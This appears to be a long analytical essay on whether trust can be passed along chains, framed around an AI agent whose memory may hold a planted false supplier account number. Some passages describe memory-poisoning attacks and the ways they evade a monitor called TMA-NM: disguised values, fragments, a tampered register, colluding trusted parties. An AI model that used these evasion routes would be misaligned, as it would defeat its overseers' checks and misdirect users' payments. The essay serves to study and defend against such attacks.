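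Louck also reproduced four published attacks, which succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of the 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. In a smaller test with Mem0, which rewrites memories as it merges them, half of the attacks succeeded without a defence and none of 96 did with TMA-NM. The monitor kept its labels in a separate record, so Mem0 could change a memory's text without changing its recorded origin.

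The zeros need a large qualification because Louck designed the defence, the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences, and the tests generally supplied correct origin labels. With correct labels, the rule blocks these attacks by design, so the results are mainly evidence that the software follows the rule. The rivals also failed partly because of how Louck set them up. The flow-control version treats stored memories as clean, so it could hardly stop an attack through memory. The version based on derivation links trusts an item when the links are inconclusive. MemLineage's coarse setting is stricter, and it stopped laundered summaries in its developers' tests.

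Louck tried a stricter version that refused to act when the links were inconclusive. It prevented laundering through summaries but still let through 74% of attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text. It also blocked every legitimate action with an inconclusive origin.

Tracing the value in an action back to a memory is harder outside the benchmark. In the study of 4,032 runs, the software traced values partly by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The model could also piece together an account number from several fragments. TMA-NM protects only actions, so a false memory can still distort what the agent tells Ana.

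### Approvals that nobody reads

If the monitor can't find two trusted parties to confirm a value, it needs the user's approval. Critics object that people approve such requests without reading them. Suppose Ana gets ten requests a week and one in 500 is fraudulent. She would see about one fraudulent request a year, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. By then she may be clicking "yes" from habit.

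PGP offers some indirect evidence. GnuPG's documentation reports, from what it calls anecdotal evidence, that using the web of trust properly takes a lot of time and that even security-conscious users rarely do it thoroughly. Neglecting this work is not quite the same as approving a request unread. But these users had chosen to use encryption software, so a busy business owner is unlikely to be more diligent.

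Louck's results do not answer the objection. The benchmark counts an attack as stopped when the monitor refuses the action, but in everyday use the system would then ask Ana to approve it. If she approved the false account number, the money would go to the attacker. Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often two trusted sources would be available for routine actions, and therefore how often users would have to step in.

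The main reply is to make approvals rare and narrow. TMA-NM requires approval only for consequential actions that rest on untrusted material without enough confirmation. ClawMMU treats everything the model writes as untrusted until the owner approves it, so it would probably require approval far more often. An approval in TMA-NM also covers only one action, so if Ana carelessly says "yes", she loses one payment but does not give the attacker access to the account every month.

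The threshold can also vary with the risk of the action. Louck recommends two confirming parties for routine, reversible actions, more for actions that could do serious damage, and fresh approval from the user for the riskiest. Requiring more parties makes the system harder to deceive but creates more requests. In a test where attackers controlled two independent trusted parties, 67% of attacks succeeded with a threshold of two and none with a threshold of three.

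GnuPG has an experimental option, trust on first use, that requires less work. The program stores the first key it receives for an email address and warns the user if a different one appears later. An agent could do the same with account numbers and send Ana a request only when a supplier's number changed. This would help with a supplier she has paid for years, but not here, because the first number the agent stored may be the false one.

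Narrow approvals limit the damage from inattention, but they do not make Ana more attentive. They also depend on her being able to judge what she sees, and a false account number looks much like a real one. The request should at least show the exact number, where it came from and whether it matches the register. Asking her to type the number from an old invoice would be slower, but harder to do without looking.

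### What would let M2 justify a payment

The table shows when TMA-NM would let the agent pay, assuming that the agent looks up the supplier by the name Ana gave.

| What supports the account number | Decision |
|---|---|
| M2 alone | refuse, or ask Ana |
| M2 and five more notes from the same page | refuse, or ask Ana |
| M2 and the register | refuse, or ask Ana |
| M2, the register and a separate confirmation from the bank | pay, and raise M2's trust |
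| M2 and Ana's approval of this payment | pay once |
| The register alone, with M1 and M2 not retrieved | pay |

Oddly, as the last row shows, the register can justify the payment by itself if the agent never retrieves M1 or M2, but its confirmation is not enough if M2 supports the number. This is because the two-party requirement applies only when an untrusted memory supports the value. So it does not protect Ana from an attacker who changes the register if the agent takes the number directly from there. A firm worried about this could require two sources for every new account, wherever the number came from.

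The same gap applies to honest mistakes. If the agent miscopied a digit from the register into M3, the monitor would find no untrusted source and allow the payment. TMA-NM tracks who could have influenced a value, so the firm would still need to check the number against the register before paying.

Ana's approval permits one payment but leaves M2 untrusted, so the agent would have to ask again next month. The two confirmations raise the trust of M2 itself, so the agent can make later payments to that account without asking again.

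Ana can supply one of those confirmations by phoning the supplier on a number she already has, asking for the account number and typing it into a message to the agent. The monitor would label her message as coming from the user, and the register would be the second trusted party. If both match M2, the agent can make the monthly payments.

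## Does trust survive being passed from person to person?

Ana trusts her bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper trusts a website that lists suppliers' account numbers. One view is that trust is at least partly transitive, so Ana has some reason to trust the website too, though a little less with each link. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue against this assumption. They object to any system in which one person can add to the things another person trusts without that person's consent or even knowledge. Reducing trust at each link would not answer their objection, because Ana would still be exposed to a risk she never chose.

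### The argument against transitivity

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an everyday example of trust failing to pass from one person to another. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Carol is attracted to Bob, so she gives him excellent service. Bob honestly recommends her, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was right to trust Carol, but his reasons applied only to him.

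The Overcoming Bias blog post *The transitivity of trust* offers a more general explanation of why friends of friends disappoint. Your friend Eric has repeatedly seen James be reliable, so he expects James to be reliable with you. You have seen a series of different friends of friends, many of whom let you down. On this account, Eric's sample is more misleading than yours.

Christianson also tries to prove that trust is transitive, in order to see where the proof fails. He treats trust as a rule: Alice trusts Bob about a claim if, whenever she believes that Bob has asserted it, she believes it too. She trusts his competence if she believes the claim whenever she believes that he does. Now suppose that Alice trusts Bob's competence, Bob trusts Carol, and Alice has heard Carol make the claim. The proof goes as follows:

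1. If Bob knew what Alice knows, he would believe that Carol had made the claim.
2. Bob trusts Carol, so he would then believe the claim.
3. Alice trusts Bob's competence, so she should believe it as well.

The proof would work even if Bob were a liar. The mistake is in step 1. Carol was talking to Alice, and she might have told Bob something else, or he might have understood the same words differently.

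In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps the backup copy of Bob's secret key, and someone threatens to shut her down while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key so that Bob doesn't lose it, or destroy it so that nobody else gets it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes it literally. Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, yet Alice now believes something false, even though Bob has said nothing to anyone.

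An agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the bookkeeper leaves a note in the firm's files that the supplier's account is unchanged. To Ana, that means the number on last year's invoices. An agent that has only M1 might think the note confirms the number from the web page. A website can also show an agent one account number and a human visitor another, so the bookkeeper's good experience with a site may not apply to what the agent reads there.

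Christianson separates trust from reliance, which passes along a chain. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* illustrates this with a flight from New York to London. If you rely on the pilot, and the pilot relies on the ground crew, then you rely on the ground crew whether you know it or not. Trust doesn't necessarily pass along this way, because you can trust someone who trusts a person you distrust.

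A derivation graph mostly records reliance. M2 relies on the web page, so if the page's number is false, M2 is wrong regardless of who trusts whom. This supports passing distrust down the graph, as the minimum rule does, but not passing trust down. Christianson adds that relying on a result need not involve risk if you can check it. His example is a software certificate based on public tests, which anyone with the skill can repeat.

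Second-hand trust can be useful even when trust isn't transitive. *A note on the topology of trust* argues that if someone you trust trusts a third person, you have a reason to trust that person, though other reasons can outweigh it. Part of its argument is that people who are competent in a field are usually good at recognising competence in it. That seems right for honest experts, but the EigenTrust spies had good records and still gave dishonest ratings.

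### Jøsang's conditions

Jøsang, who developed subjective logic, replies that trust can pass along a chain under certain conditions. One is that someone makes a recommendation. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, by Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, notes that inferring Alice trusts Claire because Bob does assumes that Bob recommends Claire to Alice. In addition, every link except the last must be referral trust, the last must be trust in the thing itself, and all of them must be for the same purpose.

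The table applies these conditions to Ana, assuming that the bookkeeper has recommended the website to her.

| What Ana trusts the bookkeeper to do | What the bookkeeper trusts the website for | Can Ana trust its account numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| judge sources of account numbers | account numbers | yes, to some degree |
| keep accurate accounts | account numbers | no, because keeping accounts is a different skill from judging sources |
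| judge sources of account numbers | delivery dates | no, because the purpose has changed |
| judge sources of account numbers | links to other good sources | no, though it could support a further link in the chain |

Requiring a recommendation resolves the backup key case, because Bob recommended nothing to Alice. Christianson revises his own definition in a similar way, so that Alice should believe a claim only if Bob makes it to her. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, and both reject a system that finds out whom Bob trusts and adds those people to Alice's list.

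The garage example is harder for Jøsang's conditions to handle. Bob recommended Carol to Alice, Alice trusted him to recommend garages, and both links had the same purpose. All the conditions hold, yet Alice still gets a worse deal than Bob. One could narrow the purpose to servicing ordinary customers' cars, but Bob has no experience of that and could not honestly recommend Carol for it. The conditions rule out many bad chains, but they can't guarantee that the recommender's experience applies to anyone else.

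### Predicting trust on Epinions

Researchers can measure how often people agree with the people they trust. Epinions was a website where users reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) used the site's network of 131,829 users and 841,372 links, about 85% of which marked trust. For each of 3,250 randomly chosen links, they hid the link and predicted from the others whether it was trust or distrust.

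They considered four ways in which one link could suggest another.

| Method | What the system knows | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | Ana trusts Ben, and Ben trusts Cleo | Ana trusts Cleo |
| Co-citation | Ana and Ben both trust Cleo, and Ben also trusts Dev | Ana trusts Dev |
| Transpose trust | Ana trusts Ben | Ben trusts Ana |
| Trust coupling | Ana trusts Ben, and Ben and Cleo trust some of the same people | Ana trusts Cleo |

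With B as the table of who trusts whom, the four methods together give

C = α₁B + α₂BᵀB + α₃Bᵀ + α₄BBᵀ

where the raised T swaps rows and columns, as it does in EigenTrust. The combined version used weights of 0.4 for direct propagation and for co-citation, and 0.1 for each of the others. Multiplying by C repeatedly carries the inferences further through the network.

Only direct propagation follows the pattern that Christianson disputes. Co-citation alone did about as well, although Guha and colleagues had expected direct propagation to do best and the other methods to add little. Co-citation uses similarity of judgement, much as a shop recommends books that similar customers bought. It does not infer anything about Ana's view of Cleo from the fact that Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Cleo.

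Because trust links were common, a program that always guessed "trust" would be wrong only about 15% of the time. The researchers therefore also reported error rates on a balanced set of 498 trust links and 498 distrust links, where always guessing "trust" would be wrong half the time. The best version had an error rate of 6.4% on all the links and 14.7% on the balanced set.

Much of that accuracy came from the last step, which turned a score into a yes or no. A single cut-off for the whole site gave an error of 25.3% on the balanced set, and a cut-off for each user gave 22.0%. The best method ranked the new person among the people the user had already judged, then checked whether the nearest ones were mostly trusted or distrusted. This cut the error to 14.7% with the same scores. A score passed through a network seems most useful when the user has made enough judgements of their own to compare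 it with, which is a problem for fixed thresholds like those of MAP-Graph.

The evidence on path length is mixed. In a test on 1,000 links using direct propagation of trust alone, the error on balanced links fell from 30.0% after one round to 15.3% after four, then stopped falling. Across all the links, however, the error was lowest after the first round, at 12.0%. Most pairs were only two steps apart, so longer paths could add little.

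The film website FilmTrust used the shortest trust paths it could find. To predict how much a user would like a film, it looked for ratings from people the user directly trusted. If there were none, it looked for ratings from the people those people trusted, and so on, stopping at the first distance where it found any. It then gave more weight to ratings from people with higher trust. Its predictions were more accurate than both the film's average rating and the predictions of a common method based on how closely users' past ratings matched.

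These results are weaker evidence for transitivity than they look. They show that people who are close in a network often judge alike, but the tests on Epinions measured whether one user would trust another, not whether the other deserved it. If a popular reviewer fooled everyone, a method that predicted everyone's trust in him would score perfectly. Every link on Epinions also had roughly the same purpose, finding good reviews. Film ratings are a matter of taste, so a friend with similar taste is a good guide even if the critics disagree. Similar taste doesn't help with checking a supplier's account number, which is right or wrong for everybody.

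### Passing on distrust

Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which gave them a reason to cheat. The site added distrust links about six months after its launch, partly to deal with this. Guha and colleagues compared three ways of handling those links: ignoring them, letting distrust spread through the network as trust does, and letting it spread only one step. With one-step distrust, Ana disregards the opinions of anyone she distrusts. If she trusts Ben and Ben distrusts Cleo, she becomes warier of Cleo, but Cleo's opinions of others don't affect her.

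The table gives the errors on the balanced set with the best method of turning scores into decisions. These calculations used only the result after 20 steps.

| Method of passing trust | Distrust ignored | One-step distrust | Distrust spreads like trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | 17.5% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Co-citation | 19.0% | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| All four methods | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

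One-step distrust was also best with the other two ways of making the final decision. The pattern was less clear when the researchers instead added up the results of all the steps, giving less weight to later ones. Using distrust sometimes made those predictions worse, particularly with direct propagation.

Letting distrust spread causes trouble because it is unclear what two distrust links in a row mean. If trust is +1 and distrust is −1, multiplying two distrust links gives +1, so the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. Suppose Ana distrusts Ben and Ben distrusts Cleo. Trusting Cleo makes sense if Ana thinks that Ben's values are the opposite of hers. But if Ana only thinks that Ben has poor judgement, and Ben thinks even less of Cleo, then Ana should distrust Cleo strongly.

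Multiplication can also produce absurd results. Suppose Ana trusts Ben, Ben distrusts Cleo, and Cleo trusts Ana. Multiplying around the loop gives 1 × −1 × 1 = −1, so Ana distrusts herself. With direct propagation and one cut-off for the whole site, letting distrust spread gave an error of 36.5% on all the links, more than twice the error from always guessing "trust".

Researchers who study networks with positive and negative links call these two readings balance and status. Under balance, multiplying the signs along a chain of links gives the sign of the link between the people at its ends. Under status, a trust link means "this person ranks above me" and a distrust link means "this person ranks below me".

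| Ana's view of Ben | Ben's view of Cleo | Balance predicts that Ana will | Status predicts that Ana will |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust | trust | trust Cleo | trust Cleo |
| trust | distrust | distrust Cleo | (no prediction) |
| distrust | trust | distrust Cleo | (no prediction) |
| distrust | distrust | trust Cleo | distrust Cleo |

The theories contradict each other only in the last row. In that case, the safer course for an agent is to infer nothing, because an attacker could exploit either inference. Under balance, an attacker could publish a false account number on one site, then raise the agent's trust in it by denouncing it on a second, obviously fraudulent site. Under status, an attacker could lower the agent's trust in the official register by having a distrusted site denounce it.

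Distrust of a person also works differently from distrust of an input. If Ana distrusts Ben, she has little reason to rely on his opinion of Cleo, but she can still trust Cleo for other reasons. But doubt about a page has to extend to every copy of its account number, so the one-step rule that did well on Epinions would be wrong for a derivation graph.

### The record of the OpenPGP web of trust

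Epinions users could trust someone with one click. The OpenPGP web of trust, in which users of PGP and GnuPG vouch for one another's keys by signing them, required more care and has a longer public record. Users upload their keys and signatures to keyservers that anyone can search. According to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, only about a third of the keys had a signature from another key in January 1996, and a sixth had two or more.

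Signatures are most useful within a strongly connected set, where a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. The largest such set contained 1,291 keys in February 1996, according to *Analysis of PGP keyserver web of trust* (1996). It had grown to almost 45,000 by December 2009, when Ulrich, Holz and colleagues downloaded the whole database for *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011).

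| December 2009 | Keys |
|---|---|
| All keys on the keyservers | 2,725,504 |
| Valid keys that had given or received a valid signature | 325,410 |
| Largest strongly connected set | 44,952 |
| The most that any key in that set could reach within five steps | 40,100 |

The largest set held about 1.6% of all the keys. Most other sets contained a single key, and most users outside the largest set could verify few others. Keys in the largest set were about six steps apart on average, slightly more than the five that GnuPG allows, but a quarter of them could still reach more than 30,500 others within that limit.

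These figures are upper limits, because the keyservers do not record whom each user trusts to check keys. Most keys in the largest set had only one or two signatures, too few for GnuPG's option of three marginally trusted signers, so they could be accepted only by users who fully trusted a signer. About half of the signatures were not returned, although two people who meet to check each other's identity could easily sign each other's keys.

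The set was otherwise robust. Ulrich and colleagues had to delete about 14,000 keys at random to halve its size, or about 5,000 if they started with the best connected. Three organisations had signed thousands of keys, but deleting them still left a set of 42,455. The researchers also found clusters that partly matched real social groups. In about half of the clusters, at least 80% of the keys had e-mail addresses under the same top-level domain, such as a country's. They concluded that the web probably worked well over short distances and for people who signed keys often.

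This evidence shows how rarely usable chains existed, but not how often a chain led to an impostor's key, because nobody counted that. Old links were another weakness. Leiding and Dähn (2016) point out that the usual ways of calculating trust in this network did not account for whether the e-mail addresses in a chain still worked.

Ulrich and colleagues thought an attacker was unlikely to deceive people by creating many false identities that signed one another's keys, because users would have to choose by hand to trust those identities. Another weakness was that anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key on the keyservers, which never deleted anything.

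Robert Hansen's *SKS Keyserver network attack* describes how unknown attackers used this in the last week of June 2019 to flood his key and that of Daniel Kahn Gillmor, another well-known contributor. Gillmor's key received about 55,000 bogus signatures, and Hansen's received more than twice as much data as Gillmor's. According to Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, GnuPG usually could no longer import his key from the keyservers. On a computer that already had the flooded key, checking one of his software signatures took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

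GnuPG's rule would have given the bogus signatures no weight as evidence that a key was genuine, but the program still had to process them. An agent's memory could have the same weakness if outsiders can add links to its graph. An attacker could attach thousands of worthless "verified by" links to the entry for the company register, and the agent would have to read them all before ignoring them.

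GnuPG responded within two weeks. *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* (Koch, 2019) announced on 9 July that the program would by default ignore all signatures by other people that came from keyservers. Koch, GnuPG's main developer, acknowledged in a note to the code that this made keyservers unusable for the web of trust (reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*). A new keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, went further and did not distribute other people's signatures at all. It also withheld the name and e-mail address on a key until the owner of the address had confirmed it.

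People had reasons besides the attack to give up on the public web of trust. A contributor recalled in a comment on the news site LWN (2019) that Koch had called the web of trust inherently broken almost two years earlier. Koch thought that only technical people could understand it, that it did not scale, and that it revealed who had met whom and when.

Vouching for keys lasted longer in communities with a shared purpose. One example is Debian, a volunteer project that makes a version of the Linux operating system. *Are you strongly connected?* (2003) reports a count of Debian's network made just before a large key-signing event at the project's conference, with the hope that as many members as possible would end up in one connected set. But *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, by Wolf and González Quiroga, explains that an ordinary web of trust was not enough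 for Debian on its own. A central authority did not suit such a flat organisation, so the project adopted a curated web with its own keyring.

Other Linux communities also depended on signed keys. The day after GnuPG changed its default, Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, complained that the change broke the program that installs software on Arch Linux. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, were less exposed to the attack. Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, was not worried about them because they were skilled, close-knit and largely self-sufficient. Developers continued to release tools for this kind of use. David (2023), in *Pretty graphics for the Web of Trust*, describes a feature of Sequoia that draws the links between keys, including the keys of people who work on the same software.

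A small firm is more like Debian than like the public keyservers. It has a limited number of suppliers, staff who know one another, and a reason to keep its records in order. These conditions favour having someone maintain a short list of sources over calculating trust across everything the agent has ever read.

### Documents and memories as links in the chain

Everyone in the garage story can judge other people, as Bob does when he decides whether to recommend Carol, but a web page or a stored note cannot judge anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether one can trust such things. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen observes that on most accounts only agents can be trusted, because trust involves expecting something like goodwill. He argues that another kind of trust consists of no longer questioning whether something will do its job. A climber can have that attitude to a rope,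 or a busy person to an online calendar.

An agent can treat M1 the same way, by using the account number without asking where it came from. But M1 cannot give the agent a reason to trust the web page or M2, just as a climbing rope gives its owner no reason to trust the next rope. In Jøsang's terms, a document can only be the last link in a chain, because the earlier links need referral trust. If a page links to another site, whoever added the hyperlink is making the referral, and that may be the page's owner, an advertiser or a spammer.

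The agent is therefore the only possible recommender in the chain from the web page to M2. However many notes the agent writes, Ana has only its judgement to rely on.

People can also answer for their recommendations. If Bob keeps recommending bad garages, Alice will stop asking him, and he may care what she thinks. Christianson mentions a version of trust that is transitive, in which the parties underwrite one another. If the bookkeeper agreed to cover any loss from using the website, Ana could accept the recommendation without knowing much about the site. A memory cannot cover a loss or care about its reputation. The company that runs the register and the firm that supplies the agent could offer guarantees, but each would be guaranteeing its own product.

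In the supplier case, if the bookkeeper has used the web page for account numbers and honestly tells Ana that they were always right, Ana has a reason to raise the page's score above 0.3. M1 and M2 can then inherit the higher score. The agent's decision to copy the account number doesn't give her a reason to raise the score, unless she has some evidence of how well the agent chooses its sources.

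## Can many independent sources be told from one source repeated?

Suppose the agent finds the supplier's account number on five web pages, each with a trust of 0.3. If the pages are independent, the usual formula gives a combined trust of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. If four of them copied the fifth, the combined trust is 0.3. Only the first figure is above the 0.60 that MAP-Graph requires for an ordinary action.

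The formula doesn't account for the pages' agreement, which can be evidence that the number is correct or that the pages share one origin. Five independent pages as poor as these would all be right only about once in 400 times, but they would almost never all make the same mistake. So if they are independent and agree, the number is almost certainly correct. However, copying would produce agreement every time. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on Ana's estimate, before seeing the numbers, of the chance that all five pages share one origin. It assumes ten possible wrong numbers, as in the earlier examples of truth discovery.

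| Chance of a shared origin | Chance that the number is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.30 |

To reach 0.60, the chance of a shared origin must be below about 0.3%. Hardly anyone could be that sure that five unfamiliar web pages don't share an origin. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives real cases of false reports that spread from source to source, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a claim that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

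### Fake accounts and rings of praise

One person could also run all five pages. Creating many identities to gain the weight of many people is called a Sybil attack. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. A system can also make fake identities harder to create. Traupman describes schemes that require some computing work, or a test that is hard for programs to pass, for each new account.

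Neither approach stops collusion, in which real people with real accounts agree to praise one another. Mutual praise has a strong effect in methods based on a random walk, such as EigenTrust. In the earlier example, peer Z came last of three. Suppose Z now creates a fake peer, S, and the two give all their trust to each other, while everyone else's ratings stay the same.

| | X | Y | Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
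| Before | 0.365 | 0.412 | 0.223 | – |
| After | 0.269 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.249 |

Z moves from last place to first, and even the fake account ranks above Y. A walker who reaches Z now moves back and forth between Z and S until the next jump back to the starting peer. With a 20% chance of a jump at each step, the wait averages five steps, and each step adds to the attacker's score. A larger ring would divide the same total among more accounts.

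### Cheng and Friedman's result

The main negative result proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) is that no symmetric scoring method can prevent an attacker from improving its rank with fake accounts, except useless methods such as giving everyone the same score. A method is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the accounts changes nothing. PageRank is one example. According to Loiseau's lecture slides for *Network Economics* (2016), the result holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

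Suppose Mal ranks below Ada but can create unlimited fake accounts. Mal copies every account in the network, including Ada's, and all the links between them. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric method must give the fake Ada the same score as the real one. Mal therefore controls an account that ranks as high as Ada's.

Measuring trust from one viewpoint breaks the symmetry. If Ana is the starting point, the fake half of the network gets no trust unless someone she trusts links to it. But a starting point isn't enough by itself, since the ring still worked in EigenTrust, which has one.

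Loiseau lists a method called PathRank as resistant. It scores each account by the best single path from the starting point. Every path to Mal's fakes runs through Mal, so no fake can score higher than Mal. Mal also can't overtake Ada by withdrawing a recommendation, because anyone whose best path runs through Mal already ranks no higher than Mal. However, PathRank resists fake witnesses by giving no credit for additional paths, so it is little help in deciding what five pages are worth.

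Maximum flow does give credit for extra paths. It treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity, and an account's score is the most that could flow to it from the starting point. Here too, a fake can't score higher than its owner. But suppose Ana's link to Mal has a capacity of 5, her link to Ada has 3, and Mal's link to Ada has 5. Ada scores 8 and Mal scores 5. If Mal cuts the link to Ada, Ada's score falls to 3 and Mal overtakes her. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that maximum flow protects ranks, but this example supports Loiseau's view that it doesn't.

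Stannat and colleagues identify a more serious problem, which is that even if no fake identity can score higher than its owner, a hundred fakes can each have the owner's score. If the agent adds up their claims, the attacker has a hundred times as much influence.

### Advogato

*Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) distinguishes methods that judge each account separately from those that judge a whole group together. Judging the group together solves the problem of a hundred fake accounts, because the fakes have to share a limited supply of trust. Levien used this approach on Advogato, a community site for free software developers that opened in 1999. Members certified one another, and the site used those certifications to calculate whom to accept.

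Each account has a capacity that depends on its distance from a trusted starting account, here the founder. Trust flows out from the founder in whole units. An account that receives any units must keep one, which makes it an accepted member, and may pass the rest to accounts it has certified. The program looks for the flow that gets the most accounts accepted.

In this example, the founder has certified A, B and C. A has certified D and E, and B has certified F. An attacker has fooled C into certifying 100 fake accounts.

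| Account | Capacity | Units received | Units passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 2, to D and E |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1, to F |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2, to fakes |
| D, E and F | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| 100 fakes | 1 each | 2 in total | 0 |

All seven honest accounts get in, along with two fakes. To see why there can't be more, draw a line between the honest accounts and the fakes. Only C's certificates cross it, and C can pass on at most its capacity minus one. The attacker could create a million more fakes that all certify one another, but those links lie beyond the line and bring in no new units. In general, the number of bad accounts accepted is at most

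Σ (capacity of x − 1)

where the sum covers every honest member x who has certified a bad account. If B had been fooled as well, the limit would be four. If the attacker had fooled the founder, it would be at least eight, so mistakes close to the starting point cost the most.

In his blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Jesse Ruderman objects that an attacker may be able to increase members' capacities. A member's capacity depends on their distance from the founder, so an attacker who can choose which other members the fooled members certify can bring many fooled members closer to the founder. The attacker's gain can then grow with the square of the effort. A reply to the post points out that the proof still holds if attackers can only get fooled members to certify bad accounts, so the guarantee depends on what kind of mistake members make.

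Advogato ran until 2016, with mixed results. Some controversial people gained the right to post on the front page, and critics took this as proof that the method had failed. But Levien wrote on MeatballWiki that Advogato used the method only to decide who belonged to the community of free software developers. A real developer can belong to that community and still be wrong. A later chapter, *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, concludes that the site's methods met their goals, but warns that the assumptions behind the calculation must match how the site actually works.

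For an agent, the main assumption is that honest sources seldom certify bad ones. That may be true of a register that checks companies before listing them, but it is much less true of hyperlinks.

### Tolerance in place of immunity

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) conjectures that no decentralised reputation system can fully combine generalisability, trustlessness (needing no central authority) and resistance to Sybil attacks. The system it proposes aims for tolerance, accepting that fake identities will gain something but limiting how much.

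Stannat and colleagues measure that gain as a ratio. They divide the total reputation of all the attacker's accounts by the reputation that the attacker's real contributions would earn if those accounts were merged into one. A ratio of two may be tolerable, but the system is in trouble if the ratio keeps growing as the attacker adds accounts. This happens when maximum flow is applied to each account separately.

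In the EigenTrust example, the operators could limit the ring by making the walker jump back more often. If the chance of a jump rises from 20% to 50%, the walker spends an average of only two steps in the ring.

| Chance of a jump | Z alone, before the attack | Z and S together, after it | Z's rank after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.223 | 0.559 | first |
| 50% | 0.131 | 0.222 | third |

The ring still gains, but it no longer overtakes anyone. The drawback is that trust doesn't spread as far. Before the attack, the score of X, the starting peer, is now 0.574 instead of 0.365, and an honest newcomer several links away would get very little trust.

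Tolerance suits file sharing better than payments. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms, outside information about bad users or avoiding high-stakes uses for protection.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

The five websites may have copied one another even if real, separate companies run them. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for detecting copying from the contents alone. Two careful sources often agree on the truth, but they rarely make the same mistake unless one copied the other.

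For two sources, let k_t be the number of facts on which they share the true value, k_f the number on which they share a false one, and k_d the number on which they differ. Let ε be the error rate, n the number of possible false values for each fact, c the share of a copier's data that it copies, and α the probability of copying before looking at the data. The odds that one source copied the other are then

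α/(1 − α) × [(1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε)]^k_t × [(cn + ε − cε)/ε]^k_f × (1 − c)^k_d

With the settings Dong and colleagues used for real data (α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100), the odds that one of two sources copies the other start at 0.25. Each shared true value multiplies these odds by 1.2, each difference by 0.2, and each shared error by about 400. Suppose two directories each list account numbers for the same ten suppliers.

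| Same and right | Same and wrong | Different | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | more than 0.99 |

The program then reduces the votes of likely copiers. If three sources agree and each pair has a 0.99 probability of copying, the first gets a full vote, the second about 0.21 and the third about 0.04, for a total of 1.25 instead of 3. Copiers keep some weight because some of their data may be independent.

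To identify shared errors, the program needs to determine which values are false, but it has to discount copies first. It therefore alternates between the two steps, as other truth discovery methods do with claims and sources. In the researchers' example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about everyone, while the fourth and fifth copied the third, with some changes. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. In the first round, the program calculates a 0.87 probability of copying between the first two sources because they agree on three people. This falls to 0.18 once it has discounted the real copiers and revised its list of true values. It ends up with four correct employers, or all five when it also estimates each source's accuracy.

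Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops. They used it to work out who wrote 1,263 computing books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and treating similar lists as partial agreement | 89% |

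Of 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, 508 probably involved copying. The ten most copied shops were not especially reliable, and a majority vote among them was right only 58% of the time. In simulations with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a simple majority vote. Copiers confirmed one another's values, so the program rated them as accurate and gave them even more weight. This makes plain truth discovery seriously risky to use on the web.

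The method is also weak against the attack that worries Ana. The researchers added dishonest sources to a simulated set of 25 honest ones, only five of which were independent. A thousand dishonest sources that copied one another exactly could not establish a single false value, but four could if the original was right about everything else and the others filled in a fifth of their data at random. Such a group needed more than 700 members to establish five false values, but an attacker who wants Ana's money needs to establish only one, the account number.

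### A belief built on citations

Copying can also create the appearance of evidence even when everybody names their sources. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used for it.

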